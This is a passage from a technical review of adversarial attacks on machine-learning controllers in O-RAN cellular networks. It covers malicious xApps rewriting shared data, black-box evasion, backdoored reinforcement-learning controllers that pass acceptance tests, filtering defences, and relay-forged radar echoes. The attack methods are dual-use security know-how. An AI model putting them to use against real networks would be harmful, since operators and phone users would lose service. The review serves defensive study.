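An xApp developer has legitimate access to functions that read measurements and read or write shared storage. Habler and colleagues assume that such a developer controls only his or her own application, so the damage depends on what that application does. A developer of the RIC's own software could compromise every application on it. Neither has to be malicious, because Habler and colleagues also count insiders whose software gives someone else a way in. The attack through the software of the company SolarWinds and the flaw in the logging library Log4j both exposed many organisations through software they trusted.

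The O-RAN Alliance asks that each xApp have only the permissions it needs. It warns that if two xApps can share an identifier, a malicious one could pass for a legitimate one and the operator might not be able to tell which one acted. The document explains one of its ratings by stating that the Alliance had not yet specified security measures for installing xApps and had no framework for testing them. *Covert Communication Channels in the O-RAN SC Near-Real Time RIC* (Balint, Thimmaraju and Schmid, 2026) reports that the isolation between xApps in the open-source reference RIC is incomplete, although the flaws it describes leak data between xApps and do not alter measurements.

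How realistic this position is for an attacker depends mostly on how the operator chooses its software. The attack is difficult if the operator installs only a few xApps from vetted suppliers. It would be much easier with an open marketplace and automatic installation, particularly if most xApps could write to the records that others read.

### The training data

Habler and colleagues write that an attacker who practises on a substitute model needs the same knowledge for poisoning as for evasion, namely the model's general task and the statistical properties of its data. Poisoning also requires write access to the training data. According to the O-RAN Alliance, someone who controls a data source can poison a model knowing only its inputs and outputs. An attacker who also knows the algorithm and its settings can poison the model more slowly, which is harder to notice. Some of the data may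 also come from outside the network, from sources whose security the operator does not control.

Habler and colleagues assume that an outside supplier of data or models may control the whole training process. This conflicts with their summary table, which gives the same supplier only about as much access as a phone user. Full control is realistic wherever an operator buys a finished model, because the supplier trained it. The threat then depends on whether the supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, has a reason to corrupt the model.

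Riggio describes how false data could enter through the non-real-time RIC, which monitors network performance and adjusts its policies accordingly. A malicious rApp could misreport performance or bias the training data, causing the RIC to issue gradually worse policies, none of which looks suspicious by itself. Riggio supports this with illustrative scenarios, not an experiment, but the access the attack requires is plausible because rApps normally read and supply data. Riggio adds that the O-RAN specifications do not require cryptographic signatures on rApp packages, so an operator may be unable to verify that a package is the one the developer released.

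### Does openness add risk?

The O-RAN Alliance says that the attack surface "expands considerably" in O-RAN because of new components and interfaces, software from several suppliers on shared computers, open-source code and machine learning. Riggio compares this with closed networks, where a few trusted vendors controlled the whole product and an outsider needed inside knowledge to attack its private interfaces. Published interfaces and third-party applications lower that barrier. Riggio concludes that O-RAN applications need the same scrutiny as older network equipment, not that operators should avoid O-RAN.

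Liang and Zhang (2026), in *Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G*, accept that open interfaces enlarge the attack surface but argue that openness also helps operators defend the network. In a closed network, the operator waits for the vendor to find and fix a flaw. In O-RAN, the operator can isolate or replace one component, patch it without changing the rest, and install another company's detector on the same xApp platform that an attacker could use to get in.

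Many of the risks are not new. A phone can send false reports to a closed base station as easily as to an open one. The O-RAN Alliance adopts 3GPP's lists of threats to base stations and virtualised network equipment, and adds only those specific to O-RAN. It notes that jamming affects every wireless technology and that false base stations have been a problem since second-generation (GSM) mobile networks.

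Openness makes little difference at two of the six positions, the air and the phone. It makes more difference at the E2 link, where attackers can work from a documented format but defenders also have a standard place to apply encryption. It makes the most difference at the database, where applications from different companies can write records that others treat as correct. Training data fall in between because, as Liang and Zhang point out, traditional vendors are also building AI into their equipment, where operators can do little to intervene. Closed development does not rule out a corrupted supplier either. Habler and colleagues cite two cases, Log4j, which is open source, and SolarWinds, which sold a proprietary product.

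## What happened in experiments that altered a controller's live measurements?

Researchers have tested O-RAN software with false live data since 2022. According to Aizikovich and colleagues, Habler and colleagues altered a phone's signals that year and caused models for anomaly detection and service quality to produce wrong outputs. In three of the later studies, a malicious application inside a RIC overwrites data that another application reads. In others, the attacker is in a cell or near the phones.

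### The first attack through the shared database

Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, attacked an xApp that recognises radio interference. The xApp ran on a laboratory version of the near-real-time RIC, while MATLAB simulated the base station and its users. The simulator uploaded scalograms, which are images similar to spectrograms, to a server used as the shared database. The xApp downloaded each image and wrote its classification back. The simulated base station switched to a more noise-tolerant data encoding if the xApp reported a chirp (interference that sweeps across frequencies), moved to another frequency if it reported a steady tone, and did nothing if it reported no interference.

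The attacker was a second xApp that could overwrite the stored images and had full knowledge of the model, a standard image-recognition network. On unaltered test images, the model was right 98.5% of the time for recorded signals and 99.9% of the time for simulated 5G signals. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 4%, accuracy on the simulated signals fell to zero. A cruder attack lowered it only to 33%, which is the level of guessing among the three kinds of simulated signal.

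Average network capacity fell in simulations with 1 to 100 users. The xApp often mistook other signals for chirps, so the base station changed its encoding unnecessarily and lost more bits.

### Why a small change can reverse an answer

A classifier scores each possible answer and picks the one with the highest score. This divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, and the border between two regions is the model's *decision boundary*. Training places the boundary so that it separates the examples in the training data. Those examples cover only a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and elsewhere the boundary may lie very close to ordinary inputs, in directions in which real signals never vary.

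The number of inputs matters too. An image of 128 by 128 pixels has 16,384 inputs. If a barely visible change to each pixel moves the score by 0.0001, and all the changes move it in the same direction, the total shift is about 1.6, which may be enough to change the answer. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.01. Ordinary radio noise is random in this way, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail on a change of the same size that is fitted to it. This is also why the attacker's knowledge of the model gets so much attention in these experiments.

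A steering decision also has a boundary. If the forecast is 20 megabits per second for cell A and 19.5 for cell B, overstating B by 3% is enough to move the phone to B. This mistake does little harm because the two cells are almost equally good. A reversed decision does serious harm only when the false input hides a large difference between the options.

### The same attack over real radio signals

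Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, ran their experiment on a testbed with real transmissions. The testbed had one base station, one user device, one jammer and a near-real-time RIC connected through a simplified version of E2. The xApp decided whether there was interference on the uplink, the signal from the device to the base station. If it found interference, the base station adapted its modulation and coding scheme, which sets how much data each transmission carries. Otherwise the base station used the fastest setting.

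Chiejina and colleagues built two versions of the xApp and kept both networks small so that they could produce outputs within the control loop's one-second limit. One classifies spectrograms and has about 164,000 parameters. The other has 6,546 parameters and takes 60 input values, from 15 successive reports of four KPMs: signal quality, throughput, the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, and the current modulation and coding scheme.

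The malicious xApp, which again had full knowledge of the model and write access to the database, tried to make a jammed signal look clean. With changes of up to a tenth of the input's range, accuracy fell from 98% to zero for spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% for KPMs. Chiejina and colleagues attribute the KPM version's slightly better resistance to its having fewer inputs. Even at 3% of the range, a person could see the changes in the spectrogram, but nobody was looking at the images and the model had no way to detect the changes.

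Chiejina and colleagues measured the effect on the network by sending uplink traffic for three minutes and turning on the jammer halfway through. When the xApp worked properly, the base station adapted to the interference. When the xApp read altered data, the base station kept the fastest setting, more data blocks arrived with errors, and throughput fell. They show these effects as distributions and do not give a single percentage for the loss.

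In this experiment, the jammer caused the damage, and the false data stopped the network from responding to it. An attacker would therefore need both a transmitter near the base station and a malicious xApp in the RIC. Without the jammer, the false data would have left the device on the fastest setting, which is correct for a clean channel.

The malicious xApp also had to alter the newest record before the other xApp read it. One pass through the loop took about 546 milliseconds with spectrograms and 56 milliseconds with KPMs. A crude but fast attack reduced throughput slightly more than a thorough one, which Chiejina and colleagues attributed to the extra time the thorough attack needed.

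### An attacker who cannot see the model

Full knowledge of the model is a strong assumption, since an xApp developer would not normally have access to the internals of another company's model. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack without that assumption. The malicious application could only observe the target model's inputs and outputs and write to the data. It could not inspect the model, see its training data or query it. The attack relied on a substitute model trained on the observed inputs and outputs.

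One target was the interference xApp from Chiejina and colleagues' study, on a similar testbed. Without knowledge of the model, the attack needed much larger changes. Using a single change, prepared in advance and added to every spectrogram, Gajjar and colleagues obtained these accuracies with their best substitute:

| Largest change, as a share of the input's range | Accuracy of the interference xApp |
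|---|---|
| 5% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 98.8% |
| 20% | 89.2% |
| 30% | 74.5% |
| 50% | 37.3% |

A fully informed attacker had reduced the accuracy to zero at 10%. Gajjar and colleagues call their attack comparable to one with full knowledge, but they are comparable only if the attacker is allowed to make larger changes, which are easier for a person or a monitoring program to notice.

Here too, calculating a new change for each spectrogram was too slow. It took 1.4 seconds with one substitute model and 4 seconds with another, so 64.5% and 87.5% of the spectrograms respectively would have reached the xApp unaltered. The prepared change caused no such delay and affected the network more steadily. The base station failed to adapt to the jammer, errors rose, and throughput fell.

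The other target was a power-saving rApp, which had much more time to make each decision. Each sector had one coverage cell and two capacity cells, and the rApp could switch off the capacity cells when demand was low. Its model took as input the share of radio resources in use in each cell of its own sector and neighbouring ones. It then chose one of six actions, turning the first capacity cell, the second, or both on or off. Gajjar and colleagues trained the model on 40 days of data from a real city-wide network.

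With changes of up to 50% of the input's range, attacks using the most successful substitute model made the rApp take a wrong action in 90.0% of attempts and the particular action the attacker wanted in 68.8%. With changes of up to 5%, these rates were 7.5% and 1.2%. If the range runs from an empty cell to a full one, a 50% change could make a cell at 80% load look like one at 30%. That is closer to forgery than to the imperceptible changes these attacks are known for.

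Gajjar and colleagues then tested the effect on a commercial network emulator from Keysight. The attack switched off two of six capacity cells at a busy time, and downlink throughput dropped suddenly. The emulator placed 10 devices in each coverage cell and up to 55 in each capacity cell, according to slides for a 2026 talk by Gajjar and colleagues. A coverage cell could therefore suddenly have to serve several times its usual number of devices, which helps explain the size of the drop.

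### A cell that attracts users with false reports

Aizikovich and colleagues connected a simulated network of six cells and 50 moving devices to the open-source RIC and ran the actual steering xApps on it. The attacker had no software in the RIC. One cell altered the KPMs it reported about itself, and the quality-prediction xApp then forecast better service there than the cell could provide. The attacker knew which steering method the network used and, like the attacker in Gajjar and colleagues' experiment, worked from a substitute model. Each attacked run started from the same conditions as a run without the attack.

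The dishonest cell served an average of 4.27 devices in the honest run and 10.61 in the attacked run, an increase of 148.5%. Aizikovich and colleagues report 248.5% more devices, but that figure is the attacked average as a percentage of the honest one. Almost all of the gain came from one neighbour, whose average fell from 14.34 devices to 8.21. In a test with two dishonest cells, one served 2.46 times as many devices as in the honest run and the other 1.54 times as many, while the same neighbour lost half of its devices.

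These figures show a clear gain for the dishonest operator if payment depends on the number of devices served. The effect on users is much less clear. Aizikovich and colleagues argue that the moved devices get worse service than they would have had elsewhere, but they report only the number of devices in each cell, not the devices' data rates. In the honest run, the neighbour that lost devices was the busiest cell and the dishonest operator's cell was the emptiest, so some of the moved devices may have lost signal strength but gained a larger share of a less crowded cell. Without data rates, there is no way to tell which effect was larger.

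### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike the classifiers above, which give single answers that are right or wrong, a controller trained by reinforcement learning makes a series of decisions. Researchers therefore usually measure an attack by how much reward or service the controller loses.

Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, attacked an agent that allocates resource blocks, the small units of time and frequency that a base station assigns to devices. They simulated four base stations and 40 devices in a crowded city. The devices belonged to three groups: video users, sensors, and services that need very short delays, such as communication between vehicles. The training data came from 89 hours of experiments on Colosseum, a large wireless network emulator. The agent observes channel quality, transmission power, data rates and queue lengths.

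Ergu and colleagues describe an attacker who uses fake or compromised devices and jammers to distort the signals the agent relies on. In their experiment, the attack instead made small, direct changes to the agent's observations, with full knowledge of the model. The share of allocation attempts that succeeded fell from 82.58% to 22.26%, a drop of about 60 percentage points. The abstract gives the damage as 77.74%, which is the share of attempts that failed under attack.

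Users' data rates fell less than this suggests. The average rate dropped from 3.39 to 2.36 megabits per second for video users, from 0.14 to 0.12 for sensors and from 0.05 to 0.03 for short-delay services. The short-delay services had the largest proportional drop, at 40%. Slow allocation also harms them because the network discards packets that have waited too long. A simpler attack hardly changed the share of successful attempts, which stayed at 82.01%, but it reduced the video users' rate to 3.01 megabits per second.

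Balakrishnan and colleagues measured the effect on users more directly. Their xApp, which chooses a cell for each phone, also used reinforcement learning. Their main measure was the *coverage rate*, the data rate that all but the worst-served 5% of users exceed. Without an attack, the xApp raised the coverage rate by an average of 54%. The attacker's goal was to crowd as many phones as possible into a few large cells, leaving the others underused. An attacker with direct access to the model's inputs reduced the coverage rate by up to 50%. Interfering with the phones' measurements reduced it by up to 25%, according to Aizikovich and colleagues' summary of the study.

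If the average gain and the largest losses applied to the same network, a 50% loss would leave the coverage rate at 0.77 times its level without the xApp, so the worst-served users would be better off without the learned controller. A 25% loss, from the more realistic attack, would leave it at about 1.16 times that level, so the xApp would still be worth having. This calculation is rough because interference would also degrade a simpler method of choosing cells.

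*Slicing* divides one network into parts with different service guarantees. *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* (2026) tests an agent that allocates resources among these parts. The attacker is a learned program that imitates the agent's decisions and jams the transmissions it expects. The agent's measurements stay accurate because the interference they show is real. The jamming caused lasting breaches of the service guarantees, but after it stopped, the agent kept learning and its performance moved back towards its earlier level. A controller might not recover as well from false reports, which may leave it nothing accurate to learn from.

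### Estimates of harm without an attack on a controller

Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025), in *KPI Poisoning*, consider false reports from a compromised base station or from an attacker on the E2 link. Despite the title, these attacks count as evasion in the terminology of Vassilev and colleagues because they change live data. The researchers rate how serious the consequences would be for six uses of the near-real-time RIC. They rate the risk as high for traffic steering, where false reports can cause needless or harmful handovers, and for energy saving, where they can switch off cells and leave areas without coverage. They rate it as moderate for resource allocation, service guarantees for slices and the steering of beams from large antenna arrays. They rate it lowest for tuning the experience of particular applications, because only users of those applications would notice.

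Alimohammadi and colleagues' ratings are expert opinion, because no controller made a decision in their study. They ran an emulated network of 50 devices and three base stations for three hours, but used it to test a detector of altered reports. Gajjar and colleagues' emulator test supports the rating for energy saving. Aizikovich and colleagues' study shows that false reports can cause many handovers, but it does not show that those handovers harm users.

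### Wrong answers and worse service

| Study | Set-up and task | Access assumed | Data altered | Clean data → altered data | Effect on the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapavath and colleagues | Lab RIC, simulated network; classify interference | Write access to database, full knowledge of model | Images of the signal | Accuracy 99.9% → 0% (simulated signals) | Lower capacity, more lost bits, in simulation |
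| Chiejina and colleagues | Radio testbed, one device; detect interference | Same | Spectrograms or KPMs | Accuracy 98% → 0%; 97.9% → 3.7% | Lower throughput and more errors while a jammer was on |
| Gajjar and colleagues, xApp | Similar testbed and task | Database access, sight of inputs and answers | Spectrograms | Accuracy about 98% → 37.3% at the largest change | Lower throughput and more errors while a jammer was on |
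| Gajjar and colleagues, rApp | Emulator; switch cells on and off | Same, in the non-real-time RIC | Cell load | Wrong action in 90.0% of attempts at the largest change | Two of six capacity cells off, sudden drop in throughput |
| Aizikovich and colleagues | Open-source RIC, simulated network; steer traffic | Control of one cell, knowledge of steering method | The cell's own KPMs | 4.27 → 10.61 devices in the dishonest cell | Neighbour lost devices; data rates not reported |
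| Ergu and colleagues | Simulation; allocate resource blocks | Full knowledge of model | The agent's observations | Successful allocations 82.58% → 22.26% | Video users' data rate down from 3.39 to 2.36 Mbps |
| Balakrishnan and colleagues | Connection-management xApp; choose cells | Model inputs, or interference near phones, with knowledge of the model | Model inputs or signal strengths | Coverage rate down by up to 50%, or 25% with interference | The coverage rate is itself a measure of service |
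| Alimohammadi and colleagues | Emulation; no controller attacked | Control of a base station or the E2 link | KPMs | None measured | Estimated, not measured |

Accuracy weights all errors equally, but their effect on users depends on what the network does next. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that sending a phone to its second-best cell counts as a successful attack on the model even though the user may hardly notice, so they designed their attack to overload cells instead. Similarly, the power-saving rApp would affect few people if it mistakenly switched off a capacity cell at four in the morning, but in Gajjar and colleagues' test it did so when the cells were busy.

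The two measures can also change by different amounts. Ergu and colleagues found that the number of successful allocations fell by 82%, from 52,511 to 9,473, while the video users' data rate fell by 30%. In Chiejina and colleagues' testbed, the model was wrong about every altered spectrogram, but the device still got some data through. A figure such as "accuracy fell to zero" therefore describes the model, while throughput, errors or dropped connections show the effect on the service.

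### The distance from a working network

None of these experiments ran on a commercial network. The two simulation studies that give a layout cover between four and six cells, and the radio testbeds have one base station and one device. A real base station serves many devices, so misleading the controller about one of them may have a smaller effect on overall performance, or a larger one if the controller moves the others in response. Chiejina and colleagues also used a deliberately strong jammer, so that a missed detection would clearly reduce performance, and left weaker interference to future work.

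The attacked models are small and do simple jobs. The testbed xApps choose between two answers, and one of them has fewer than 7,000 parameters. The published results do not show whether larger models would resist altered measurements better or give an attacker more inputs to use. Gajjar and colleagues note that their attack still needs testing on traffic steering, resource scheduling and controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

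The assumption most generous to the attacker in the three database studies is that the malicious application starts out inside the RIC with permission to change records that another application reads. Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, argue that this is plausible, although they ran no experiment. They note that a malicious xApp costs far less than a fake base station or a jammer, and that harmful applications get into phone app stores despite checks. They also cite an O-RAN Alliance study that found that the databases lacked authentication or authorisation.

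The written specifications have since become stricter. According to Gajjar and colleagues, the RIC must now limit each application's permissions and authenticate an xApp before it may use the shared database. A correctly configured RIC would therefore refuse the writes their attack depends on. They argue that the attack could still work if an operator makes a mistake, such as granting write permission when read permission would be enough or leaving default passwords in place, or if someone tampers with a trusted supplier's software. As evidence that such lapses happen, they cite breaches at telecom companies in Britain, Japan and South Korea, but those breaches exposed customer data and did not involve a RIC.

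An attacker who controls only phones does not need the operator to make such a mistake. Mayhoub and colleagues, in their November 2026 survey, list networks of compromised devices that send false measurements as a threat to O-RAN data. The closest experiments, by Ergu and colleagues and by Balakrishnan and colleagues, both assume an attacker who knows the model.

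## What can poisoned training data do to a learned controller?

Poisoned training data changes the controller itself, unlike altered live reports, which leave it sound. The harm is in the model's weights before the operator installs it and remains until someone replaces or retrains the model.

Reinforcement learning gives a poisoner a lot to work with, because both the inputs and the goal come from recorded telemetry. Each training record holds an observation $o$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ that followed and the next observation $o'$. A common training method moves the estimate $Q(o,a)$ towards

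$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a'),$$

where $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less. A false reward spreads. Because $y$ includes the estimated value of the next situation, an inflated reward in one record raises the estimates for the decisions that led up to it.

These records often come from someone else. The O-RAN specifications require controllers to train offline before deployment, so that a half-trained one cannot cause outages. Training is also expensive, and *ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing market in ready-made xApp policies. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* notes that an operator may install a bought model as it is or train it further on its own data. Further training does not guarantee a clean model. The O-RAN Alliance lists backdoors that carry over from the original model to the one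 built on it.

The simplest result is a controller with a lasting bias. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) gives exaggerated interference reports and falsified KPMs as examples of false training data whose effects persist for as long as the model is in service. An attacker can also corrupt rewards over the air, as the jammer in *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing* did by making transmissions fail. That agent recovered because it was still learning, so a controller with frozen weights could not recover in the same way.

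### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

A backdoored controller behaves like two controllers in one:

$$\pi^{\dagger}(o) = \begin{cases} \pi(o) & \text{if the pattern is absent,} \\ a_{\text{bad}} & \text{if the pattern is present.} \end{cases}$$

Here $\pi$ is a competent policy and $a_{\text{bad}}$ is the action the attacker wants. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) defines a backdoor as stealthy if the backdoored controller performs as well as a clean one on the unpoisoned task. An ordinary acceptance test measures that performance, so the backdoored controller passes.

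Testing more inputs does not help much, because a controller that reads eight KPMs over 20 time steps has 160 input numbers. Even if each could take only ten values, there would be $10^{160}$ possible inputs, and normal traffic covers a tiny fraction of them.

Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Plan2Cleanse*, measured how often different searches find a hidden pattern. They planted backdoors in a controller for a simulated O-RAN network. The pattern was a sequence of actions by another participant in the network, not a single odd reading. Each search had up to 1,000 simulated episodes, and they repeated it from 500 random starting points. The figures show the share of searches that found a working pattern:

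| Search method | Pattern nearly always works | Works sometimes | Rarely works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random inputs | 1.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| PolicyCleanse, an earlier method | 94.9% | 48.4% | 12.1% |
| Plan2Cleanse | 93.6% | 90.6% | 73.5% |

Plan2Cleanse searches for attacks by trying sequences of actions in the simulator, spending more effort on those that reduce the controller's reward. It does not need the model's weights or clean data, and it raised no false alarms on clean controllers. It can also simulate alternatives during operation and replace the controller's action when a known pattern begins to appear. This restored the average data rate to more than 11.5 gigabytes per second, compared with 12.1 for a clean controller, and took about 26 milliseconds per decision.

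The method needs a simulator that resembles the real network, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss rare patterns. By default it looks for large falls in reward, so an operator worried about a backdoor that quietly favours one company's users would have to define that outcome as a warning sign.

### A poisoned controller on a running network

*How to Poison an xApp* (Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoored xApp on a running network. The xApp divides a base station's 50 resource blocks among three slices, for broadband, machines and short-delay services, by choosing one of 21 allocations. Its reward is the ratio of the blocks users receive to the blocks they request. Its training data came from a public data set from the Colosseum emulator, which holds 73 hours of measurements from seven base stations and 42 users. The backdoor was meant to deprive the broadband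 slice of blocks.

Two published attacks corrupt training at different moments. In *inner-loop* poisoning, the attacker alters observations and rewards step by step, as the agent collects them. In *outer-loop* poisoning, the attacker waits for a run of experience to finish, then alters the record before the agent learns from it. Rathbun and colleagues, who introduced the distinction, point out that both attacks need the same access to the training computer, but the outer-loop attacker knows how the run turned out.

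The inner-loop attack, TrojDRL, almost completely failed. When the pattern was present, the controller took the attacker's chosen action less than 1% of the time on average. The outer-loop attack, SleeperNets, reached about 90% in some configurations and only a few percent in others. Heavier poisoning did not reliably raise the success rate, and sometimes the controller seemed to settle on the bad action all the time. An acceptance test would catch such a crude attack, because the controller would perform badly from the first day.

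Lacava and colleagues tested the xApp live on a near-real-time RIC in Colosseum, where it controlled one base station with one broadband user. For about 21 seconds it behaved normally and gave the user's slice around 30 blocks. When the pattern appeared in the KPMs, the allocation dropped to 3 blocks and the user's throughput fell by 87% on average. The abstract calls this a degradation of network performance, but the test had only one user. The queue of data waiting for that user also halved because the sending software slowed down to match the connection, so an engineer watching only the queue might have concluded that demand had fallen.

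In the experiment, the attacker controls the training, as a dishonest vendor on an xApp marketplace could. Lacava and colleagues think an attacker who can alter only the data is much less likely in O-RAN, and they left that case for later work. Their result therefore applies more to buying models than to phones or cells inserting false reports into an operator's own logs.

### Filtering the pattern out of the observation

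Uddin and colleagues tested a smaller controller with two actions, one that maintains service quality and one that degrades it. It reads 160 numbers from 20 successive reports of eight KPMs, which are data rate, error rate and modulation and coding scheme in each direction, plus two measures of signal strength and quality. They poisoned it with two inner-loop and two outer-loop attacks, and this time the inner-loop attacks worked too. The smaller number of actions may explain the difference, since Lacava and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to their controller's larger set of actions.

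With the pattern present, the controller's average return fell from about 0.17 to between −3.8 and −4.7. The return is the sum of the rewards over 50 decisions, with each reward counting 1% less than the one before. Most of the drop comes from a fixed penalty subtracted for every harmful action. At a penalty of 0.12, fifty harmful actions alone lower the discounted return by about 4.7. With the penalty set to zero, the return under attack was −0.16. Because the test used recorded data, the drop reflects how often the controller chose wrongly and doesn't measure how much service users would lose.

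The defence, ORAN-DEFEND, filters the KPMs before they reach the xApp, without inspecting or retraining the model. It relies on correlations between KPMs. When signal quality improves, for example, errors fall and throughput usually rises. Genuine inputs therefore vary mainly along a few combinations of KPMs, which define the *safe subspace*. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues developed the idea on video games in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

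The operator first runs the xApp somewhere it trusts, such as a closed test cell, and records clean inputs. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds the directions in which these inputs vary most, and the filter keeps 20 of the 160. If $\mu$ is the average clean input and the columns of $U$ are the directions kept, the filter replaces each live input $s$ with

$$\hat{s} = \mu + UU^{\top}(s - \mu)$$

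and passes $\hat{s}$ to the xApp. The size of the part it removed, $\rho = \lVert s - \hat{s} \rVert$, serves as an alarm score.

Suppose a controller reads only signal quality and throughput, scaled so that 0 is the average of each. In clean data the two rise and fall together, so genuine reports lie close to the line where they are equal. An attacker changes a true report of (2, 2) to (3, 1). The filter moves the report to the nearest point on the line by replacing both numbers with their average, which restores (2, 2). The part it removed, (1, −1), has a length of about 1.4, so the filter raises an alert if nearly all clean reports lie within 0.3 of the line. A false report of (−1, −1) would lie on the line and look like ordinary poor reception, so the filter would pass it unchanged.

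In the main test, the filter brought the return back to within 0.05 of normal for all four attacks, which Uddin and colleagues count as 100% recovery. The alarm score separated altered inputs from clean ones almost perfectly. However, they had confined the pattern to the directions that the filter removes, so success there was close to a mathematical certainty. The more informative test let the altered KPMs vary in the ways genuine ones do:

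| Attack | Share of the change outside the safe subspace | Recovery with the filter | Recovery with an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL (inner-loop) | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets (outer-loop) | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept (outer-loop) | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL (inner-loop) | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

In the last two cases the alarm did little better than chance. The autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce clean inputs from a compressed version, did much better because it can follow curved relationships between KPMs as well as straight ones. A small classifier separated clean from altered inputs perfectly, but it was trained on labelled examples of both, and an operator facing an unknown backdoor would have no altered examples.

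### What the filter costs and assumes

Uddin and colleagues do not report how the filtered controller performs when there is no attack. Chen and colleagues measured this on two Atari games for the earlier filter by Bharti and colleagues. With the filter, the score without an attack fell from 1.000 to 0.973 in Pong and from 22.93 to 21.46, about 6%, in Breakout. The O-RAN test could not easily have revealed such a drop, because the right action was always to maintain service. A controller that ignored its inputs and always chose that action would have shown full recovery.

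The filter also raises false alarms. It alerts when $\rho$ exceeds the level that 99% of clean inputs stay below, so about one clean input in a hundred triggers it. With a controller that decides once a second, that would be about 36 false alerts an hour.

The filter also has a proven limit on the loss under attack, which depends on how much genuine variation the filter discards. The limit is too loose to reassure an operator of this controller. It multiplies the square root of the discarded variation by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 for the $\gamma$ of 0.99 used here, and by a constant for how sharply the controller reacts to its inputs. Even with the smallest discarded variation that Uddin and colleagues report, 0.69, the limit is about 8,300 times the constant, while the largest return possible under the proof's assumptions is 100. The limit is therefore informative only for controllers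 that barely react to their inputs.

The filter depends on clean samples. Uddin and colleagues normally used 2,048, and eight were enough in the main test, though that task was forgiving because it had only one right answer. When a tenth of the samples contained the altered inputs, the filter treated the alteration as normal variation, and in the second test its recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero.

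An operator that trains its own controller can defend against poisoning during training. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and has the models vote, so a poisoned record can corrupt only one model. Accuracy stayed above 80% with 15 parts, but adding more parts lowered accuracy because each model had less data to learn from. The test used ordinary photographs, not KPMs, and the method does not protect a model that the operator receives already trained.

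### How poisoning differs from altering live reports

A live attacker has to be in position each time it wants to cause harm and, as the slower attacks by Gajjar and colleagues showed, must work fast enough to alter each report in time. A poisoner does the work once, with no deadline, and a vendor's corrupted model could reach every operator that buys it. But access to the training is harder to get, and a backdoor usually needs live access as well, to make its trigger pattern appear. Protecting the E2 link and the shared database therefore makes a backdoor harder to set off. It would not stop a pattern like the one Chen and colleagues planted, because a participant can produce that pattern through its own behaviour without altering any report.

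The harm from poisoned training data can also last longer. False live reports stop doing harm soon after they stop arriving, unless the controller has learned from them. A poisoned model can stay in service for a long time without raising suspicion, and Losada and colleagues add that managers may plan the network around its decisions.

Poisoning is also harder to trace than an altered live report. An altered report leaves evidence close to the harm, because the sender's log and the database will disagree. With poisoning, the cause may lie months back in a data set that the operator never held. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* suggests keeping the training history in a shared ledger that nobody can rewrite. The ledger could show which records went into a model and who supplied them, but not whether the measurements were true when they arrived. A backdoor does leave a trace with the operator, because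 its pattern has to pass through the live KPMs. If the operator kept them, an investigator can feed them to the model again and see whether the bad decision comes back.

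## How can a replayed or forged radio signal create a false target?

Poisoning a training set or rewriting a database requires access to software. Echo-based sensing can also be attacked without that access, because the base station measures radio waves, and anyone nearby can transmit them. Researchers have created false objects this way in simulations and indoor tests with Wi-Fi and 5G signals. None of these tests had a RIC attached, so the results don't cover how a controller would respond to the false measurements.

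### How a delayed copy becomes an object

When a base station calculates distance from delay, the calculation assumes that the signal spent the whole delay travelling to an object and back. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same inference in dedicated millimetre-wave radars.

A relay makes the assumption false. Suppose a relay at distance $R_a$ from the base station receives the signal, holds it for a time $\delta$ and sends it on. The copy comes back after $\tau = 2R_a/c + \delta$, and the usual formula gives

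$$\hat{R} = \frac{c\tau}{2} = R_a + \frac{c\delta}{2}.$$

A relay 50 metres away that holds the signal for one microsecond creates a false target at 200 metres. The receiver measures only the total delay, so it can't separate the time the signal spent in the air from the time it spent inside the relay.

The rest of the processing works as it would for a real echo. The copy carries the same user data as the signal just sent, so the data cancel and leave a bright cell on the range-Doppler map. A recording of yesterday's traffic would carry different data and spread across the map as noise. An attacker therefore has to replay the signal almost immediately, whereas an old KPM report can be replayed later. Fixed reference signals are an exception because they repeat, so an older recording of them can still match.

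A small change in the copied signal's frequency can make a false target appear to move. In Saifullin and colleagues' radar, a slight, unintended tuning mismatch made a stationary leak appear to move. A relay can also make a small device look like a large vehicle by returning a stronger signal than a real echo. A real object scatters a little of the signal in all directions, so its echo fades with the fourth power of distance. A relay transmits with its own power, so its signal fades only with the square of distance on the way back.

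A simple relay cannot retransmit a signal before receiving it, so the false object always appears farther away than the relay. The copy also arrives from the relay's direction, so a base station that measures angles will place the false object on the line from the station through the relay.

### How a real object disappears

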